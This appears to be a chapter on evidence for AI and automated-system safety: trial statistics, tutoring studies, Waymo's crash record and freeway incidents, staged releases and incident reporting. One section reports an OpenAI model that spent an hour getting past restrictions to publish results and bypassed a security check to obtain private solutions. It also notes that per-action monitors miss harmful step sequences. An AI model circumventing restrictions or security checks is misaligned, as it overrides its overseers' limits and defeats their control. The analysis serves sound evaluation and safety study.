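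The statistical standard for a new causal claim is a p-value below 0.005, which is stricter than the usual 0.05. Sierra Leone's gain (p = 0.029) and the gains at the 19 universities (p = 0.019 and 0.038) do not meet it. Neither does METR's 19% slowdown, because its confidence interval begins at 2%, close to zero. A school may reasonably try a cheap tutor on weaker evidence, but it should not treat any of these effects as settled.

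The tutoring trials also differ in how well they measured learning. An outside organisation wrote the Sierra Leone tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Final grades are a less direct measure, because they can include coursework and depend on who marks it. The hours METR measured are similarly indirect when the quality of the code also changes.

The guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the length of a trial, so that readers know what the researchers tested. Google and Fab AI deliberately let the version change, because an ordinary classroom would have received the update too. Pupils used Gemini 2.5 Pro for about six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three, so the estimate combines the effects of both models. It is closer to what a school would experience, but only if later updates help as much as that one did. Fixing the version would have given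 a clearer estimate for a model that schools would soon stop using.

A similar choice arises when people in the comparison group use AI anyway (contamination). Students at Maryland could use ChatGPT whether or not their course had the assistant. The trial is therefore a poor test of AI against no AI, but a fair test of adding the university's assistant to what students already have, which was the provost's decision.

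The guidelines advise treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and AI. By that rule, Maryland's trial supports a conclusion about an assistant that mostly answers directly and that instructors may promote as much or as little as they like. To test tutor mode, the university could randomly assign it to half of the courses and provide class time to use it. Even then, the instructors who volunteer may be more interested in AI than those who will receive the assistant in a general release.

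## Failures that appeared only after release

If Maryland offers its assistant to all 40,000 students, some will use it in ways that nobody in the trial did. Any release brings new people, tasks and conditions, and sometimes a failure that had shown no sign in testing. A single incident proves that a particular circumstance arises in real use and that the system can fail in it, but it can't show how often the system fails. Investigators can then ask whether a rule had excluded that circumstance from the tests, the testers had missed it by chance, or it hadn't existed yet.

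### A model that kept working for longer

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

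In one incident, the model was told to share its results only inside the company, but participants in the benchmark it was working on were instructed to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another incident, it bypassed a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI's controls mostly judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

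The first incident happened while OpenAI was testing the model's research ability, not during ordinary work. The test exposed the failure, although nobody had meant it as a safety test. It gave the model enough time and a reason to persist.

#### Why the length of a run matters

A longer run gives a model more chances to do something wrong. If the chance of a serious failure is 0.1% in every hour, a 100-hour run has about a 9.5% chance of failing (1 − 0.999^100). A tester could work out the risk of a long run from short runs alone if the hourly risk stays the same.

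OpenAI's experience suggests that short tests can miss failures that appear in long runs. Its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and a model that needs an hour to find a weakness will never find it in a twenty-minute test. If a model never fails in its first ten hours and then has a 1% chance of failing in each further hour, it has about a 60% chance of failing during a 100-hour run. But a tester who runs it 1,000 times for ten hours each will see no failures in 10,000 hours. By the rule of three, that would seem to limit the risk to 0.03% an hour, or about 3% for a 100-hour run.

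More ten-hour runs would not help, because the test would still leave out hours 11 to 100, just as the test in the earlier example left out voice calls. The tester has to include some runs as long as those in real use, which is expensive when real runs take days or weeks.

Calculator hacking could show up when OpenAI replayed old conversations with a new model, but logs from earlier models could not have contained this sort of persistence, because those models stopped and went back to the user. In that sense, the condition did not exist yet. But once OpenAI had the new model, it could have run it for days in a sealed environment before giving staff access. By then, leaving out long runs was closer to excluding them by rule, even if nobody had written down that tests should be short.

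#### From incidents to evaluations

OpenAI used the failures to build new adversarial tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. To check the monitor, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access for staff, and several weeks later it had seen no further serious circumvention.

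OpenAI also reports that doing better on the tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. For anyone who wants to copy the method, this is the most important claim, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. The claim is plausible because the tests came from the same kind of work. The quiet weeks after access resumed are only weak evidence for it, because the training, the monitor and the better view for users were all introduced at the same time, and staff may have become more careful about what they asked the model to do.

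Better evidence would be the number of serious attempts per thousand hours of work before and after the training, counted by the same monitor. The count should include attempts that the monitor stopped. Otherwise, a model that makes just as many attempts but gets caught would look like one that makes none.

Another weakness of the replay, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that the model doesn't always repeat the same action, partly because of chance and partly because the company couldn't rebuild every situation exactly. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the reason may be only that it lacked whatever prompted the original failure.

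### Waymo's average and its freeway closures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has a much longer public record. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020.

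*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by IIHS, a highway safety research institute, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police.

Waymo's comparison uses the reweighting described earlier. Human crash rates differ from one part of a city to another, so Waymo weights them by how much its own cars drive in each part. It can't do the same for time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. Weighting also can't reveal much about crash rates in snow, because the cities in the comparison get hardly any.

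The size of the improvement also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's injury-crash rate is fairly steady across the five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. Although the mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even with no deaths, Waymo says it still has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone.

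Waymo's benchmark for human drivers excludes freeways, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025) dates the start of public driverless freeway trips to November 2025, for selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Within a year, Waymo's cars had driven into closed roadworks on at least four days.

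| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks six times | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software |
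| 5 November | Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame | California barred driverless freeway trips on 11 November |
| 6 November | On Interstate 280, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic | The same order |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes the spring events. A company committee reviewed the incidents within days. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who posted a video of the ride in May and wrote of having "felt utterly helpless". Potter describes the autumn events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and reports that footage of the police encounter had spread widely before the order became public.

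The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. Its service on city streets continued.

#### How both records can be right

The crash comparison and the freeway ban concern different roads and different outcomes. The comparison's count of injury crashes did not include freeways. Even if it had, the November incursion would not have been counted, because by Waymo's account it involved no collision or injury. Injury-crash counts leave out near misses, such as a car driving at speed past road workers without hitting them.

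Even if there had been ten more injury crashes, all of them in roadworks, the total would have risen only from about 182 to 192, and the improvement would have fallen from 82% to 81%. That average fairly describes the risk to an average road user in those cities, but it gives almost no information about how often a car fails to notice the cones, which is the figure that matters to someone repairing a freeway at night.

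Waymo told SFist that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, the 13 incursions in April and May would come to about one per 47,000 passes. But Waymo's figure doesn't separate freeway closures from other construction zones, many of which were presumably on ordinary streets. Twelve of the 13 incursions also happened on just two days, whereas random failures would be spread more evenly. This suggests that the software fails on certain layouts, so several cars in a row make the same mistake. The 13 incidents may therefore amount to only two or three independent failures, and the risk at a closure with such a layout could be far higher than one in 47,000.

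California's decision makes sense on this evidence. The state withdrew permission for the roads where the cars had repeatedly failed and kept it for city streets, where their record is good.

Freeway closures were already common before Waymo's launch, but a rule excluded them from the published crash comparison. It is less clear whether Waymo's tests before launch also left them out, because the recall report doesn't describe those tests. Waymo may have tested too few closures, or it may have tested many but missed the layouts that caused trouble. The first problem would call for more closure tests, and the second for more varied ones.

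### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

In the spring incidents nothing had broken. According to the recall report, the cars either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles from 2022, deals with dangers of this kind, in which a system works as its engineers built it but can't cope with the situation. The standard sorts the situations a vehicle might meet into four groups:

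| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The vehicle copes, and tests can confirm it | Engineers change the design or restrict its use, then test the situation again |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, but nobody has checked | Engineers search for these situations and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low |

A manufacturer is supposed to shrink both hazardous groups. Ordinary testing mostly works for known hazards, since engineers can set up the situation and see what the car does. They can't write a test for a situation nobody has thought of, so they search for such situations with long drives on public roads, simulations that combine conditions at random, and analysis of where the sensors or software are weakest. They set a target for the remaining risk in advance and decide how much searching without finding a new hazard would be enough to meet it. The search continues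 after release, when monitoring can move a situation from the unknown group to the known one.

Under this scheme, freeway closures were a known hazard after the April incidents, if not before, so the November incursion was mainly a failure of the remedy. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the state regulator made much the same complaint, saying that the pattern had continued despite the earlier restriction and the fixes after May.

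The standard is useful because it stops a manufacturer from assuming that a long list of passed tests settles the question of unknown hazards, but it doesn't show how many such hazards there are. Good and Turing's estimate gives a rough idea of how often new situations will turn up, but only for the kind of driving already sampled.

### Releasing a system in stages

Some hazards appear only in use, so a developer can release a system in stages and try to find them while few people are exposed and the system is being monitored. OpenAI did this with limited internal access, and Waymo did it by offering its first freeway trips to selected riders. A staged release tests the system under real conditions, without the developer having to simulate users.

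A developer can also write the stages into the rules in advance. Suppose a pilot lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made through the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

| Patients so far, with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of having missed an error that affects 1 in 1,000 patients |
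|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |

The first two stages can catch common mistakes but will probably miss a mistake that affects one patient in a thousand. That may be good enough for mild acne treatments, because the short list already rules out the most dangerous errors. The same thresholds would be far too low for blood thinners.

These figures also depend on the physician noticing every error. A physician who reads the same answers as the AI can see that it chose the wrong cream, but not that the patient forgot to mention a pregnancy or an allergy. Some reactions appear only after weeks of treatment, when the pilot may already have moved on to the next stage. Waiting for a group's follow-up results before loosening the checks would therefore be more sensible than loosening them after a set number of patients.

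The early patients may also be unusually keen on technology, and 500 of them could include very few who read English poorly. If a company expands to a new group or adds a new drug, it should return to the strictest stage for that group or drug. A staged release only slows the launch unless the company can pause the system, as OpenAI and Waymo both could.

#### Field tests outside the product

A developer may not want to experiment on customers, and an outsider usually can't. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which tests applications at three levels. Model testing checks whether the application does what its developer claims, red teaming has people try to make it fail, and field testing has people use it as they ordinarily would. One task in the pilot was to build an assistant that could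 discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a harmless stand-in for an assistant that must protect confidential information.

Because the same application goes through all three levels, a tester can see which failures appear only with ordinary users. For example, the application may reveal the ending when a viewer asks an innocent question about an actor, a failure that both a fixed list of prompts and a determined attacker might have missed.

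Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA at NIST, has since proposed a larger scheme called FRAME. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes it as a forum based at Virginia State University that would run such tests for many organisations at once. Thousands of people would work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, using the AI as they liked or ignoring it. They would report what they did, including when they got confused, worked around a mistake or gave up. A program would give the same systems scripted versions of the tasks, and both sets of results would be scored the same way.

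Comparing the two is the most promising part of the design. If a benefits chatbot answers 95% of scripted questions correctly, but only 60% of panel members end up with the right form, the chatbot's knowledge is probably not the main problem, and a better model might not help much. FRAME would also record compatibility with assistive technologies and success across languages and dialects, which most of the usage records described earlier lack.

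FRAME is still a proposal without trial results, and Schwartz and Waters say its exact measures need further work. Its panels would have a familiar problem, because members agree to take part and get their tasks from somebody else, as the people who played tau-bench's customers did. The forum would also often use substitute tasks to protect members and keep companies' data private, and a substitute may lack whatever causes trouble in the original. Before a general release, a scheme like this could find many problems with how people use AI, but it seems much less likely to find an unusual arrangement of cones or a fault that appears after two days of continuous work.

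### What incident reports leave out

Incidents have a great advantage over tests because they certainly happened under real conditions. But they are much less systematic as evidence, mostly because of how they are recorded.

Many failures are never recorded. IIHS says that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported, while companies with driverless cars report nearly everything that the rules require. Waymo therefore adjusts its human injury benchmark for the 32% of crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its 82% improvement over the benchmark would be about 74%, which is still large, but the eight-point difference depends on a national estimate that may not suit each city. With chatbots, underreporting often hides the AI system's failures instead, because users may not recognise a bad answer. Schwartz and Waters add that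 feedback buttons and incident logs lag behind events and suffer from survivorship bias, since people who have given up on a system no longer send reports.

A change in the reporting rules can also look like a change in safety. Until June 2025, companies had to tell the federal regulator about any crash with property damage. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that an injury-free crash with damage of $1,000 or less must now be reported only if a single vehicle was involved or the automated car struck something. The data therefore no longer include minor bumps in which another driver runs into a driverless car. A plot of all reported crashes over time would show an improvement that had nothing to do with the cars. Waymo stopped publishing its comparison for minor damage for this reason, though the injury figures are unaffected.

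#### Counts without a denominator

A complete list of failures doesn't give a failure rate without a measure of how much the system was used. The crash reports that IIHS studied included 89 crashes for Waymo that people would probably have reported to the police, 50 for its former rival Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company. Zoox may have had the fewest because it was the safest of the three or because it drove the least. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for the other two.

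A failure rate also has to be based on how often the system met the condition in which it failed. To judge how often Waymo's cars fail at roadworks, a reader would need the number of freeway closures they met, rather than their total mileage. For OpenAI's long-running model, a reader would need the number of hours it had worked before the incidents, which OpenAI doesn't report. Two serious incidents would be far more alarming in a hundred hours than in a million, although either rate would be a good reason to add a test.

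#### Hindsight and yesterday's surprise

Once a failure has happened, its cause looks like a condition that any competent tester would have included. Before the failure, it was one of thousands of possible conditions, most of which would have caused no trouble. To judge the testers fairly, an investigator would list the conditions they could have thought of at the time and ask how many they had the resources to test. An investigator can also make almost any failure look foreseeable or unforeseeable by changing how specifically they describe it. For example, it was obvious in 2025 that cars may meet roadworks on a freeway, but nobody could have listed every arrangement of signs and cones.

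Tests that follow an incident have the same difficulty. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions earlier trouble with flooded roads, school buses and a blackout that put out San Francisco's traffic signals. A test for dead traffic signals would not reveal a problem with school buses, and a narrow test of one closure may not even cover the next one.

A remedy can apply only in specific circumstances. Waymo's June update improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. In November, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. If the car did not detect a possible construction zone, that part of the update would not have applied.

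Developers can guard against this by turning each incident into many varied tests. They might make hundreds from one closure, with different signs, lighting, traffic and gaps between the cones, and similarly vary an agent's tools, instructions and length of run. They can then keep some incidents out of design and training, and check whether the improved system handles those too. Later incidents are the best check because the fix can't have been designed around them. By that standard, Waymo's spring fixes did not work well enough in November, and OpenAI has not yet published the figures needed to judge its own fixes.
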